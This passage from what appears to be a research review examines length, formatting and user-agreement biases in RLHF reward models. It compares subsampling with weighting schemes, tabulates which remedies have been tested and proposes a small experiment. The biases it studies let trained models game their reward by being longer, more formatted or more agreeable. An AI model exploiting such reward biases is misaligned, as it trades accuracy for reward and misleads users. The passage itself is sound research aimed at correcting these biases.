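| Kept by subsampling, at most | 89% | 81% | 74% |
| Effective share under weighting | 99% | 96% | 93% |

Weighting would therefore have avoided losing between a tenth and a fifth of the data. Keeping those pairs could recover some accuracy, especially on RLCD, but losing 11% of the pairs is unlikely to explain the nine-point drop on WebGPT. Weighting also would not have prevented the overshoot, which comes from the choice of target.

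Weights have a practical disadvantage in small batches. Singhal and colleagues updated their reward models after every four pairs, so a pair with a weight of 10 would dominate its batch and cause one unusually large step. Sampling pairs in proportion to their weights spreads the same influence over several steps, but it repeats pairs, which makes them easier to memorise. With weights as mild as those for WebGPT, around 0.9 and 1.1, the choice between weighting and sampling should hardly matter.

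### What researchers have and have not tested

Recent work still uses length balancing, mainly as part of larger methods. Zhang and colleagues use a softened version to train small reward models that select data for DPO. The selected data got worse when they removed both the balanced sampling and their length penalty. Performance also fell when they set only the penalty to zero, so the sampling alone was apparently not enough.

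Recent studies of length and formatting bias mostly compare their methods with penalties or changes to the network. For example, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* compares its method with an ordinary reward model, a length penalty and ODIN. No reward-model study from 2025 or 2026 appears to include inverse probability weighting or entropy balancing of a style cue, even as a baseline. CausalRM uses propensity weights, but they correct for which responses users rate.

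| Cue | Balancing or weighting tested | No test found | Other remedies tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Subsampling (Singhal and colleagues, Bu and colleagues); softened sampling with a penalty (Zhang and colleagues); a steep length-only rule (Wang and colleagues) | Inverse probability, entropy-balancing, overlap and content-balancing weights | Borrowed responses, penalties, separate outputs, edits to internal activations |
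| Formatting | Patterning weights aimed at style in general (Wang and colleagues); removing every pair with bold text or lists (*From Lists to Emojis*) | Weights that balance bold text, lists or headings | Correction at inference time for bold text, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks |
| Agreement with the user | None found | Any balancing or weighting, with or without conditioning on who is right | A penalty on dependence between reward and an added phrase |

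The missing experiment would take little compute. A developer could train the same base model on the same pairs four ways: unweighted, subsampled, with label-balancing weights and with content-balancing weights. Saving each model after one, three and ten epochs would also show whether the effect of the weights fades with longer training.

Accuracy on held-out pairs would not be enough to judge whether balancing or weighting worked. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and finds that none was reported with enough evidence to certify success. Singhal et al. and Bu et al. came closer than most, because they trained language models against their balanced reward models and measured the length and win rate of the output. Neither group reports whether the shorter responses had become more confident or more agreeable.
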